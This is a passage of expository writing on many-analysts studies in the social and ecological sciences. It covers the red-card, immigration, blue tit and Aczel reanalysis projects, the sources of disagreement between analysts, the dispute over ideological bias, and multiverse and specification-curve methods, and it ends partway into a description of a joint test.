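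Some of these analysts started from the same hypothesis but chose different estimands, so they were answering different questions. One correlated the total number of comments by women in a conversation with the number of women taking part, and got 0.87. That total would rise with the number of women even if no individual woman commented more. Another analyst counted each woman's comments separately and found a negative relationship.

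Schweinsberg and colleagues began with eleven hypotheses and had a few teams test them all in a pilot. They kept these two partly because the pilot teams disagreed widely about them, which suited a study of where disagreement comes from. Because of this selection, their figures cannot be used to estimate how often an ordinary research question would produce opposite answers.

### Immigration, nestlings and futures trading

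Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The organisers supplied immigration figures for 31 countries and international survey data on attitudes from up to five years between 1985 and 2016. The survey had six questions about what governments should provide, such as pensions and health care. Teams could measure immigration as the share of immigrants in the population or the yearly change in that share. They could use any of these measures and add their own data on the explanatory variables.

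Each team first reproduced the numbers in a well-known earlier paper, to get used to the data, and then submitted a plan before running its own models. The organisers promised all of them co-authorship whatever they found. The teams therefore had little reason to search for a significant result, and their plans were on record. They still produced 1,253 models, no two of them identical. About 25% of the estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicted, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest did not differ significantly from zero. (The organisers weighted these percentages so that teams with many models did not count for more.)

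The teams also had to state a conclusion. Some drew separate conclusions for the two measures of immigration, which made 89 in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and said in 12 that the data could not test it. Two conclusions picked at random would differ 55% of the time.

Breznau and colleagues described this as massive variation. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, replied that the estimates hardly varied. In 90 per cent of them, a rise of one standard deviation in immigration went with a change of less than 0.037 standard deviations, in either direction, in support for social policies. In the tutoring example, where the standard deviation was 8 points, an effect of 0.037 standard deviations would be about 0.3 points on the exam.

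Both descriptions are accurate. The original count of conclusions is the better guide to what a reader of one team's paper would have believed. Depending on the team, a politician could have learned that immigration erodes support for social policies, that it does not, or that nobody can tell from these data. But if the organisers had asked only whether the effect was large, nearly every set of estimates would have supported the same answer, so the reply by Mathur and colleagues is the better guide to what the data contain.

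Ecologists found both patterns in a single project. For *Same data, different analysts*, Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recruited 174 teams, with 246 analysts in total, and gave them prespecified questions about two datasets. Both datasets were unpublished, so the analysts could not look up an accepted answer. The questions were whether blue tit nestlings grow less when they have more siblings and whether grass cover affects the number of *Eucalyptus* seedlings.

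For the blue tits, the 141 usable estimates were convincingly negative on average, consistent with competition for food. But they ranged almost continuously from large negative effects to effects near zero, and a few were significantly positive. For the seedlings, the average of 85 usable estimates was slightly negative and not convincingly different from zero. Most estimates were weakly negative or weakly positive, but about a third were significant in one direction or the other, and a few lay very far from the rest. Someone who read only one paper on the blue tits would probably have learned the right direction of the effect but not its size. A single paper on the seedlings might have reported that grass helps them, hurts them or makes no difference.

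For the finance study *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld and colleagues (2024) gave 164 teams the same record of trades in a European stock-index future and asked them to test the same six hypotheses about that market. They found a sizable spread in estimates between teams. Breznau and colleagues list the project, alongside the brain-imaging study, as one of the larger ones to find wide variation between researchers.

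### One hundred published claims

All these projects may overstate how much analysts usually disagree, because organisers of many-analysts studies have good reason to choose questions on which analysts are likely to differ. The Edge hypotheses are the clearest case. Aczel and colleagues themselves suggest that earlier organisers may have picked areas with little consensus about method, or datasets that offered unusual freedom, and so reported something close to a worst case. If so, the conclusions of most published research might depend much less on analytic choices than these studies suggest.

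Aczel and colleagues needed a sample of studies that nobody had chosen for their ambiguity. They started with about 30,000 articles that 62 journals had published between 2009 and 2018, in fields including economics, psychology, political science, sociology, education and criminology. An earlier project had drawn a stratified random sample of 600 of these articles, sampling separately within groups so that each was represented. Aczel and colleagues worked through the 600 until they had 100 studies with usable data.

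They then took one claim from each article. The claim had to be understandable, state the direction of an effect and correspond to a single statistically significant test in the article. They removed rhetorical wording, so that "dramatically increased" became "increased". They dropped an article if all its claims were too ambiguous to match to one test. The reproducibility screening did not cover nine of the 100 studies, because nobody had tried to reproduce their original numbers.

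At least five analysts reanalysed each study. The 457 analysts completed 504 reanalyses, mostly for a fee of $100 each, and chose studies that suited their expertise. Each worked alone and received the data, the claim, the original article and all the accompanying materials. The organisers considered hiding the original method but decided against it, because many articles mix theory and analysis so thoroughly that removing one would have removed part of the other. They told the analysts to use their own judgement in planning the analysis.

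Every reanalyst had two tasks. In the first, they could run as many analyses as they liked, but had to draw one conclusion about whether the data supported the claim. In the second, they had to produce a single statistical result for comparison with the one in the article. If the article contained several analyses of the same claim, the organisers sometimes specified the exclusions or the measure for the second task, but they never specified the statistical model in full. With two tasks, agreement on the conclusion could be measured separately from agreement on the statistical result.

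Other volunteers judged whether each analysis was within the range that the scientific community could consider appropriate, and whether its conclusion followed from the results. In almost every case, they had not reanalysed the same dataset. They read a standardised description of the method and results but did not check the code line by line, so they could have missed some programming errors. Their ratings do not suggest that poor work caused the disagreement. Among analyses that the evaluators agreed were acceptable, 73% of the 74 rated high in quality reached the original conclusion, compared with 84% of the 25 rated medium.

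#### Agreement about the number

Aczel and colleagues converted the results to Cohen's *d* where they could, which gave 396 reanalysis estimates to compare with the originals. Before the study began, they had decided to call two results the same if they differed by no more than 0.05. Only 34% of the reanalyses were that close to the original, and 57% were within a wider margin of 0.20. Every reanalysis fell within 0.05 of the original in just five of the 95 studies with a known original effect size, and within 0.20 in 23% of them.

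A margin of 0.05 is strict. In the tutoring example, it equals 0.4 points on the exam. The decision about the sick pupil alone moved the estimate by 2 points, or about 0.25 standard deviations, which is outside even the wider margin. The 0.05 margin is also small compared with the sampling uncertainty in most studies. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, each group would need about 800 people for the standard error of *d* to fall to 0.05. Many of the reanalyses that fell outside the margin therefore differed from the original by less than the original's standard error.

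Larger samples did not reduce the disagreement, as one would expect from Leamer's argument about the rulers and the coin. The reanalyses inside the margin and those outside it came from studies with virtually the same distribution of sample sizes.

Effects also tended to be smaller in the reanalyses. The mean effect was 0.73 in the original results and 0.49 in the reanalyses, and the medians were 0.43 and 0.35. Aczel and colleagues note that the original authors may have favoured large effects, the reanalysts may have favoured small ones, or both. The gap could have arisen because the original authors picked specifications that gave larger effects, but not because of a lucky sample, since both sides used the same data.

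#### Agreement about the conclusion

The reanalysts agreed much more often about the conclusion. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original article, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive result, and 2% (11 reanalyses) found an effect in the opposite direction.

The results look worse when counted by study. All the reanalysts supported the original claim in only 34 of the 100 studies, and more than half supported it in 80. (The first figure is unrelated to the 34% of reanalyses that came within 0.05 of the original estimate.) The same data can therefore be used to criticize or defend published claims, depending on whether the standard is unanimous or majority support.

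Disagreement was also concentrated in some studies. If every reanalysis had had the same 74% chance of supporting the original claim, all five would have done so in about 22% of studies, and at least three in about 88%. The actual figures were 34% and 80%. Some claims therefore hold up under almost any reasonable analysis while others fail under many, and readers cannot tell which kind a claim is from a single published analysis.

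Reanalyses agreed with the original results more often for experiments than for observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without intervening. The original conclusion was reached by 82% of reanalyses of experiments and 69% of reanalyses of observational studies. All reanalysts agreed with it in 47% of experiments and 27% of observational studies. Estimates came within 0.05 of the original in 44% of reanalyses of experiments and 28% of reanalyses of observational studies. Sixty-four of the 100 studies were observational. Aczel and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory.

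#### How far this answers the objection

The sample answers the objection that disagreement appears only where organisers look for it, because the articles were chosen at random and most of the later screening should have made agreement more likely. The organisers dropped ambiguous claims and results that had failed to reproduce. They also gave every reanalyst the original article, which could have anchored their choices. A quarter of the reanalyses still did not support the claim.

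However, the objection was correct about the most dramatic results. Contradictory significant findings were nearly absent, whereas they made up a fifth of the analyses in the Edge study. A different analysis may make a typical published claim in these fields inconclusive, but it is unlikely to reverse the claim.

That reassurance is limited because every claim began as a statistically significant result in the same data that the reanalysts used. Such an estimate usually lies some distance from zero, so a different model can easily make it insignificant but has to move it much further to reverse it. Questions that people ask an automated system are not selected for having already produced a significant result. When the true effect is close to zero, contradictory answers should occur more than 2% of the time.

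Aczel and colleagues mainly compared the reanalyses with the original article, not with each other. If an original team had p-hacked its result, all five reanalysts might agree in rejecting the claim, and the study would still count as fragile. The 26% of reanalyses that departed from the original conclusion therefore reflect any bias the original authors introduced, as well as disagreement between defensible analyses. Reanalysts could have been drawn to imitate the article they were given, or to depart from it, since scientists generally get more credit for finding something new. Five reanalyses per study are also too few to show the whole range of defensible results.

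### Disagreement about size, significance and sign

The spreads in the table are not in common units, and nobody has found a satisfactory way to convert them. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, a review, tried to pool many-analysts studies in the social sciences but could use only three of the eight it considered. The brain-imaging teams had reported yes-or-no answers rather than effect sizes, the Edge results were available only as z-scores, and the immigration teams had each reported many estimates, with no indication of which was the main one.

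| Study | Question and data | Analysts | What they could choose | Spread of estimates | Split of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silberzahn and colleagues | Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? 146,028 player–referee pairs | 29 teams | Exclusions, covariates, model | Odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, median 1.31 | 20 significant positive, 9 not significant, 0 significant negative |
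| Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues | Nine hypotheses about brain activity; scans of 108 people | 70 teams | Processing of scans, model, software | Teams answered yes or no | Yes from 84% for one hypothesis, 21–37% for five, about 6% for three |
| Schweinsberg and colleagues | Do women take part more when more women are present? Do high-status people say more? 7,975 forum comments | 19 analysts | Measures, unit of analysis, covariates, model | z-scores from −7.2 to 106.3 and from −4.4 to 7.5 | Supported, not significant, opposite: 9, 2, 3 and 4, 7, 3 |
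| Breznau and colleagues | Does immigration reduce support for social policies? Surveys in 31 countries | 73 teams | Choice among supplied measures, extra data, model | 90% of standardised estimates within ±0.037 | 23 conclusions supported, 54 rejected, 12 not testable |
| Menkveld and colleagues | Six hypotheses about a futures market; trading records | 164 teams | Measures and model | Sizable, and smaller after peer feedback | Teams reported estimates |
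| Gould and colleagues, blue tits | Do nestlings with more siblings grow less? | 174 teams across both datasets; 141 usable estimates | Covariates, model | Large negative to near zero, a few positive | Mostly negative; a few significant in the opposite direction |
| Gould and colleagues, *Eucalyptus* | Does grass cover affect seedling numbers? | 85 usable estimates | Covariates, model | Mostly weakly negative to weakly positive, with extreme outliers | About a third significant, in one direction or the other |
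| Aczel and colleagues | One claim from each of 100 published studies | 457 analysts, at least 5 reanalyses per study | Nearly everything for the conclusion; mainly the model for the estimate | 34% within 0.05 of the original *d*, 57% within 0.20 | 74% same conclusion, 24% no effect or inconclusive, 2% opposite |

A z-score measures how many standard errors an estimate is from zero. It increases with sample size as well as effect size, so the z-score of 106.3 in the Edge study partly reflects how many comments an analyst counted as separate observations.

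Analysts disagreed about the size of the effect in every study that recorded it. How much this matters depends on how the estimate will be used. The immigration estimates differed by amounts too small to interest most people. The red-card estimates included both a negligible difference and a 40% one, which would call for different responses from a football league.

Disagreement about significance was also widespread, but as in the tutoring example, it could exaggerate differences in the evidence. One red-card team reported an odds ratio of 1.12 that was not significant, while another reported one of 1.03 that was. Counting significant results can also hide a real difference, because a large, imprecise estimate and a tiny, precise one may fall on the same side of the significance threshold.

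Significant results of opposite sign are the hardest to reconcile, and their frequency varied widely between studies. They did not occur among the red-card teams, were unusual in the blue tit study and were rare across the 100 published claims. In these cases the typical estimate was well away from zero, so most defensible changes to the analysis changed its size but not its sign. Opposite signs were common in the immigration study and possible in the seedling study, where typical estimates were near zero and a small shift could reverse them. In a large dataset even a tiny effect can be significant, so analysts whose estimates fall on opposite sides of zero may both report significant results.

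The Edge study doesn't fit this pattern. Analysts testing its first hypothesis found strong evidence in both directions, with z-scores from −7.2 to 106.3. They had chosen their own measures, and changing the measure can change which relationship is being tested. Contradictory answers can therefore arise in at least two ways. The effect may be close to zero, in which case the contradiction is mostly harmless if everyone reports the effect size. Or the question may be worded so vaguely that analysts estimate different quantities, and then readers can't detect the problem from the size of the estimates.

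### What happened when teams saw each other's work

Scientists normally get comments from colleagues before they publish, and these comments might remove much of the disagreement. Several organisers included such feedback in their studies.

The red-card teams submitted their methods after a first round of analysis. The organisers circulated these descriptions without the results, and each team received comments and a confidence rating from about five others on average. The teams could then change their approach before submitting a final analysis. Silberzahn and colleagues expected this stage, if anything, to bring the teams closer together, but the final odds ratios still ranged from 0.89 to 2.93.

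During later open discussion of the results, one team leader noticed a problem that the earlier written comments had not resolved. Some of the non-significant results might have come from including a player's club and league as covariates. The dataset recorded these only at the time of collection, but its red cards covered whole careers, so a card that a player received in Spain might appear under an English club. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to rerun their models without them, and let each team decide which version to keep.

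Discussion also brought the team leaders' opinions closer together. They rated how likely it was that referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players, on a scale from −2 to 2. The standard deviation of their ratings fell from 1.20 when they submitted their final analyses to 0.70 after the group discussion. They were agreeing about what all 29 analyses showed together, which no team could have seen from its own analysis alone.

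In the immigration study, the researchers took part in online discussions and ranked the quality of several other teams' models. They could change their preferred models and conclusions at any time, even after the organisers had revealed everyone's results. Breznau and colleagues report that no team did. The teams had little incentive to revise, since the organisers had guaranteed them co-authorship and they had all committed to a plan. Some results did change, but only after the organisers failed to reproduce them and told the teams about coding mistakes or mismatches between the intended model and the code.

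Feedback had a clearer effect in finance. In the project run by Menkveld and colleagues, teams first worked alone, then received written comments from outside evaluators, and then saw the papers the evaluators had rated most highly. Teams could revise their results after each round of feedback. This reduced the spread between teams but did not eliminate it.

The finance teams got detailed criticism of their work and a formal opportunity to respond, whereas the immigration teams were only given permission to change their minds. This may explain the difference, although the fields, data and questions also differed. A later economics study by Huntington-Klein and colleagues tests a stronger intervention by restricting the teams' choices in stages.

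The spread of results can also shrink without the results becoming more accurate. Comments can lead a team to fix a mistake, but a team that has seen the top-rated papers may just copy their methods. If those papers share a bias, the teams will converge on it, and their agreement will wrongly appear to confirm the result.

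## Why the human teams disagreed

All the teams in a many-analysts study have the same data, so sampling error cannot explain why their answers differ. They may have understood the question differently, made mistakes or made different defensible choices, and their beliefs may have influenced any of these. A more precise question would help if teams had interpreted it differently, and closer checking would help if they had made errors. Neither would do much to reduce disagreement among competent analysts who make different defensible choices when answering the same question.

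### Vague questions

When the sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl read the red-card teams' reports, they found at least four interpretations of the question of whether dark-skinned players were more likely to receive red cards:

- Some teams wanted to describe the difference in red cards between the two groups, whatever its cause.
- Most wanted to know whether referees discriminated, meaning that they treated players differently solely because of race.
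- Some looked for the variables that best explained red cards, and checked whether skin tone was among them.
- Others tried unorthodox methods, partly to add variety to the crowd's results.

Describing a difference and detecting discrimination require different models. If *X* is skin tone and *Y* is red cards, the descriptive model is

*Y* = α + β*X* + ε

where β is the difference that goes with skin tone and ε is everything the model leaves out. An analyst who wants to isolate discrimination has to add other possible reasons for the difference:

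*Y* = α\* + β\**X* + γ*W* + δ*Z* + ε\*

Here *W* stands for characteristics that happen to differ between the groups, such as age. *Z* stands for links between skin tone and red cards that involve no unequal treatment, such as a player's position. β and β\* are different estimands, and their values will usually differ if the added variables are related to both skin tone and red cards.

Suppose defenders get a red card in 1% of games and other players in 0.5%, regardless of skin tone. If 60% of dark-skinned players and 40% of light-skinned players are defenders, dark-skinned players would get red cards in 0.8% of games and light-skinned players in 0.7%. One team could correctly report that dark-skinned players get 14% more red cards, and another could correctly report that referees treat players in the same position alike.

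Teams that wanted the best possible prediction had reason to include variables that would mislead a team studying discrimination, such as the number of goals a player scored. A player who gets a red card leaves the match and misses the next one, so the card itself reduces the number of goals the player can score.

Auspurg and Brüderl then settled on one question, discrimination, and worked out which variables belonged in the model. They used a computer to estimate hundreds of specifications that differed in the choices still open to doubt. The results fell within a much narrower range than those of the 29 teams. They concluded that social scientists need to define their estimands more precisely, and that the red-card study had shown only that loosely specified research gives inconsistent results.

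The reanalysis shows that a fixed question can produce fairly consistent answers, but it does not show how much of the teams' disagreement came from the vagueness of the original question. Testing that directly would mean sorting the teams by the question they asked and comparing the variation within and between groups. Auspurg and Brüderl decided against this because most teams had not stated a question clearly enough to classify.

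Their method also removed sources of variation other than vagueness. Two people decided which options were reasonable, whereas the 29 teams had each used their own judgment and made their own mistakes. Auspurg and Brüderl considered their test conservative because a computer can run more specifications than a crowd can, but even hundreds of specifications can come from a short list of options. About half of the original odds ratios were already close together, so some of the narrowing must have come from losing a few outliers.

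The analysts recruited by Aczel and colleagues disagreed even about claims screened for ambiguity, so vague wording cannot be the whole explanation. When critics similarly blamed imprecision for the disagreement in the immigration study, its organisers agreed that precise estimands might solve much of the problem, but said nobody yet had the evidence to know.

### Skill and mistakes

Silberzahn and colleagues found that neither expertise nor other analysts' ratings of a team's work readily explained the differences in the red-card results, which suggests that the odd results weren't due to poor analysts. The analysts varied a good deal in experience. Of the 61, 38 had a doctorate, 17 were doctoral students and 24 had published at least one article on methods or statistics.

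Breznau and colleagues found the same thing with more teams. They surveyed the immigration researchers about their knowledge of statistical methods and of the topic. Neither kind of expertise was significantly associated with a team's average estimate or with how much the team's estimates varied.

Despite these null results, a moderate relationship between expertise and estimates could easily have gone undetected. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.37 to be statistically significant with 29 teams, and about 0.23 with 73 teams. Lack of skill might also scatter estimates in both directions, leaving unskilled teams with about the same average estimate as skilled ones.

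Some teams also made errors, which the absence of a link with expertise does not rule out. The red-card teams had trouble with the club and league variables, and the immigration teams made coding mistakes. Peer ratings would have missed many such problems. In the immigration study, for example, reviewers saw a verbal description of each model, so a good description could earn a high rating even if the code did something else.

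### Recorded choices

Breznau and colleagues also tried to trace the immigration results to particular analytic choices. They examined all 1,261 models the teams had submitted, of which 1,253 gave a usable estimate, and identified 166 choices that at least one team had made. These included which survey question to use as the outcome, which countries to cover and which estimation method to use. They then used regression to measure how well the 107 most common choices predicted the estimates.

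The recorded choices explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, which is their average squared distance from their mean. The researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%. Another 1% or so was associated with differences in the tasks and discussions that the organisers had assigned to different groups. The other 95.2% remained unexplained. Of the variance between teams alone, 82.4% was unexplained.

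Breznau and colleagues attributed most of the variation to idiosyncratic decisions, many so small that analysts do not notice making them. They called this a "hidden universe" of uncertainty.

The 95% figure does not establish that. Running the same code on the same data normally returns the same estimate, so a team's full set of choices determines its result. "Unexplained" means only that the regression could not predict the estimates from the recorded choices. Important choices may have gone unrecorded, as Breznau and colleagues believed. But the regression could also have failed because it mainly estimated each choice's average effect, while the effect of one choice may depend on the others.

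An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose teams can use two measures of immigration and two models, and get these estimates:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants' share of the population | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Yearly change in that share | −0.02 | +0.02 |

If equal numbers of teams use each combination, the average estimate is zero for each measure and each model. A regression that includes the choices separately, but not their combinations, would therefore explain 0% of the variance, even though two recorded choices determine every estimate exactly. Adding all the combinations is not practical for the real study, because its 107 choices form 5,671 pairs, more than four times the number of estimates, and far more combinations of three or more.

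A simulation by Breznau and colleagues supports this objection. They had a computer build 2,304 models from 23 listed decisions, which explained just over 16% of the variance in the results. In the real study, the figure was 2.6%, and they attributed the difference to idiosyncratic choices by the human teams. But the simulated models contained no hidden choices, so the other 84% must have come from combinations of the listed ones that the regression did not capture. A similar regression could therefore leave most of the variance unexplained even if the organisers had recorded every choice the teams made.

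Breznau later accepted much of this point. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) cites a newer simulation of the immigration data in which no single choice explained much of the variation but combinations of choices did.

Miao and colleagues used a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into categories and can learn such combinations. They applied it to 4,392 specifications for the immigration question, which AI agents had written and an AI reviewer had judged free of major errors. They trained it to predict whether an estimate was positive or negative, using seven kinds of analytic choice, the sample size and the number of country groups in the analysis.

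On specifications left out of its training, the classifier had an area under the curve of 0.92. Given one positive and one negative specification chosen at random, it would score the positive one higher 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No single choice separated the positive results from the negative ones, but the measure of immigration came closest. After adjustment for the other choices, using immigrants' share of the population multiplied the odds of a positive estimate by 0.11, while using the flow of new immigrants multiplied them by 5.3.

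This result makes it hard to maintain that the direction of an estimate depends mostly on decisions too small to record. It does not refute the variance decomposition, however, because the two analyses differ in several ways:

- Miao and colleagues trained the classifier on specifications by AI agents, which may vary in more regular ways than the work of 73 human teams.
- The classifier predicted only the sign of an estimate. Variance depends on size, and a few extreme estimates can account for most of it.
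- The agents refined their models over ten rounds, so many specifications probably resembled others from the same run. Miao and colleagues appear to have divided individual specifications, not whole runs, between training and testing, which would make prediction easier.
- They did not report how well a simpler model without combinations would have done, so some of the classifier's accuracy may come from single choices with large effects.

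A stronger test would train the classifier on some of the human teams and predict the results of the others.

The importance of the immigration measure also shows that vagueness and analytic choice overlap. The hypothesis covered both whether people support social policies less in countries with many immigrants and whether their support falls when more immigrants arrive. These are different questions, so a decision that Breznau and colleagues recorded as a choice of measure was also a choice of estimand.

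Teams' conclusions also depended on how they interpreted their estimates. *Reply to Mathur et al*, the organisers' answer to the criticism that the estimates hardly varied, reports that the rate of significant results in a team's models explained 25% of the variation in conclusions. This was by far the best predictor, but it left most of the variation unexplained, so teams with similar results must often have drawn different conclusions. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the design layer of an analysis, which produces the estimates, from the verdict layer, which turns them into a claim. Teams that agreed more on design could still reach different verdicts.

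### Beliefs

Silberzahn and colleagues found that analysts' prior beliefs did not readily explain the red-card results, although an analyst who expects or wants a particular answer may find some choices more natural than others. In the immigration study, Breznau and colleagues asked the researchers about their attitudes to immigration and whether they thought the hypothesis was true, and found no significant association between either answer and the estimates.

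Borjas and Breznau reached a different conclusion from the same project. They analysed 71 teams, whose members had rated, before seeing any data, whether immigration laws should be tougher (0) or relaxed (6). Nearly half of the researchers chose 5 or 6, 7.7% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0. Borjas and Breznau classed 31 teams as pro-immigration because more than half their members chose 5 or 6, 9 as anti-immigration because at least one member chose 1 or 2, and the other 31 as moderate.

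Each estimate is the change in the probability that a person supports social programmes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, a gap of 0.033 between the two extremes. Adjusting for the researchers' disciplines, statistical skill, experience and team size widened the gap to 0.085 (standard error 0.031), equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates.

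#### How the same project gave two answers

Borjas and Breznau blame the original regression, which included both a team's views and the features of its models. If views affect estimates by influencing which models a team chooses, a comparison between teams with similar models will remove the effect. The same would happen in the tutoring study if tutoring raised marks by getting pupils to do more practice questions. Among pupils who had done equal amounts of practice, tutoring would seem useless.

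To test this mechanism, they looked at five choices:

- whether to combine the survey questions into a single outcome
- whether to measure immigration as a share of the population or as a flow
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for the grouping of people by country and year
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. For each combination, Borjas and Breznau averaged the estimates from all the models that used it. They then replaced each model's estimate with its combination's average and repeated the comparison between teams. The gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was now 0.058, or 68% of the original 0.085. With a different measure of the teams' views, the five choices accounted for 54% of the gap.

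These percentages probably overstate how much the choices themselves explain. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. The averages for those combinations therefore came entirely from the teams whose results they were supposed to explain, so they also reflected anything else unusual those teams did.

The mechanism also cannot fully explain the original null result. Breznau and colleagues had also compared views and estimates without adjusting for the models, and still found no significant association. The differences Borjas and Breznau found between the groups were small until they adjusted for discipline. They argue that this adjustment is justified because academic training may shape both a researcher's politics and their methods. The disagreement between the two papers therefore depends on how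 they treat discipline as well as model choices.

#### The dispute over four teams

*Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) mainly criticizes the adjustment for discipline. Auspurg and Brüderl reproduced the published numbers, but argue that a coding error effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. When they restored those estimates, the association was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they constructed the outcome and weighted the models as the earlier immigration paper did.

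*No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that argues against the original finding, explains how the four teams dropped out. Borjas and Breznau had used such narrow disciplinary categories that each of these teams was alone in its category. The adjustment compares teams within a category, so a team that is alone contributes nothing to the estimated effect of beliefs. Broader categories would include these teams in the estimate again.

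Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error is false and that they see no reason to change their conclusions. Using fine-grained categories may well be a defensible choice rather than a mistake. But the finding would be just as fragile, because another defensible way of classifying four teams would still remove it.

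Both sides ran many alternative analyses. Borjas and Breznau estimated 883 models from combinations of the options in their paper, and 88% showed a significant association at a threshold of 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl estimated 84 models, varying the disciplinary categories, the weights and the other variables. According to the blog post, 81 of these showed no significant association, and the three exceptions were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants. Running many models did not resolve the disagreement, because each side chose which options to vary.

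The human evidence that beliefs affected the estimates is therefore weak. The anti-immigration group had only nine teams, and Borjas and Breznau describe their analysis as exploratory and its estimates as imprecise. They also note that some researchers may have hidden anti-immigration views, since the organisers could see their answers. The researchers' views were not randomly assigned, as they can be in experiments with AI analysts, so even a robust association would not prove that views changed the results.

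Four or five other participants rated each team's design without seeing its results. On a standardised scale, moderate teams averaged 0.35, anti-immigration teams 0.03 and pro-immigration teams −0.33. Strong views may lead to worse analyses, but the raters may also have preferred conventional designs, which tended to reproduce the null result that every team had started from. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that an unconventional model could be closer to the truth.

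### What a many-analysts study can measure

Many-analysts studies assume that greater variation in the results means greater uncertainty about the answer (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2024, *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science*). That holds only if the analysts are answering the same question and their answers deserve similar weight. Otherwise, the spread partly reflects who took part and how the organisers treated them.

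Many-analysts studies rely on volunteers. The red-card organisers recruited theirs through Twitter, academic blogs and word of mouth. Seventy-seven researchers expressed interest, 33 teams submitted a first analysis and 29 submitted a final one. These volunteers were not chosen for their expertise on football referees, and specialists might have agreed more closely because they share conventions. The immigration study recruited people closer to its topic, but so few opponents of immigration took part that it provides little evidence about how they work.

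Most participants also had little at stake, and the immigration teams could count on co-authorship whatever they found. This removes a major reason for p-hacking, so the studies probably understate how much ambition or ideology can shift a published estimate. Low stakes may also make people less careful or more adventurous. The red-card teams that used unorthodox methods could rely on other teams to use conventional ones, which the sole author of a paper cannot do. Because these effects work in opposite directions, the spread of results in a study could be larger or smaller than in ordinary research.

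The usual summaries count good and bad analyses equally. When a summary reports that 20 of 29 teams found a significant effect, an expert's careful model counts as much as a beginner's poor one. The range of estimates is even more sensitive to quality, since one bad analysis can determine either end of it. Organisers could give more weight to analyses that reviewers rate highly, but the ratings are judgements about method, which is what the analysts disagree about.

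A many-analysts study can show how far apart a particular group of analysts' answers were, but it shows much less about how each analyst reached their answer. The immigration study's organisers collected the models that teams submitted but not the ones that teams tried and abandoned. If a team with strong views reported a result that fit those views, nobody can tell whether it searched until it found that result or began with a different idea of what to measure.

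## Listing and running every defensible analysis

A many-analysts study covers only the analyses that its participants choose. A single researcher can instead list the defensible options for each analytic decision and run every combination. The results still depend on which options that researcher considers defensible.

This method has three versions. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher runs every combination of defensible choices and reports all the results, often as a histogram or grid of p-values. A specification curve shows the estimates in order of size, with the choices that produced each one listed below it, and usually comes with a significance test for the whole set. A vibration-of-effects analysis plots each estimate against its p-value.

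### Building a grid

Suppose an analyst of the tutoring study lists three choices: whether to keep or drop the pupil who fell ill, whether to compare exam marks or improvement since the earlier test, and whether to include the earlier test as a covariate. These give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations but only six distinct specifications, because once the earlier test is in the model, subtracting it from the exam mark changes neither the estimated benefit nor its p-value.

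| | Exam mark, no covariate | Exam mark, earlier test as covariate | Improvement, no covariate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the ill pupil | 6 points, p = 0.12 | 6 points, p = 0.035 | 6 points, p = 0.030 |
| Keep all 20 pupils | 4 points, p = 0.33 | 4 points, p = 0.23 | 4 points, p = 0.22 |

All six estimates are positive, with a median of 5 points, and two are significant. Excluding the ill pupil matters most, since neither of those two is significant when that pupil is included.

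Steegen et al. (2016) introduced multiverse analysis with a larger grid. They reanalysed the second of the two fertility studies described earlier, which had reported that fertility affected religiosity and political attitudes differently in single women and women in relationships. Where possible, they took their alternatives from other papers by the same researchers, which made it hard for those researchers to call them unreasonable. They used five definitions of the fertile days, two ways to estimate when a woman's next period would start, three ways to classify relationships, three options for excluding women with irregular cycles, and two for excluding women with uncertain dates. These gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations for the first of the paper's two samples. Steegen et al. dropped 60 that used one measure of cycle length to exclude women and a different one to date their next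 period, which left 120.

The original analysis of religiosity in that sample had a p-value of 0.012, but only seven of the 120 specifications (6%) were significant, which is close to the average expected if no effect existed. In the second sample, between 42% and 57% of specifications were significant for four of the five outcomes. Steegen et al. concluded that the first result was too fragile to take seriously. They advised readers to reserve judgement on the four mixed outcomes unless they had good reasons to prefer some options.

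The grid also revealed a flaw in the questionnaire. One answer, "dating or involved with only one partner", could describe either a single woman or a woman in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed the choice of how to classify that answer and cut the 120 specifications to 40. Preregistration would not have had the same benefit, because it commits researchers to one analysis without showing what results the others would give.

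### Testing the whole set at once

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, set three conditions for including a specification. It must be theoretically justified as a test of the hypothesis, statistically valid for the data, and not redundant. For example, log(*x* + 1.1) would be redundant if the list already contained log(*x* + 1).

Results from even a careful list of analyses are hard to combine because they are correlated. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015), an earlier version of the same work, described a joint test that allows for this. Its main example was a paper claiming that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Critics had published four letters proposing other analyses. Simonsohn and colleagues listed options for five decisions, including which storms to leave out and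 how to measure the femininity of a name, which gave 1,728 specifications. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more, and 1,704 were positive, but only 37 were significant.

The joint test has four steps:

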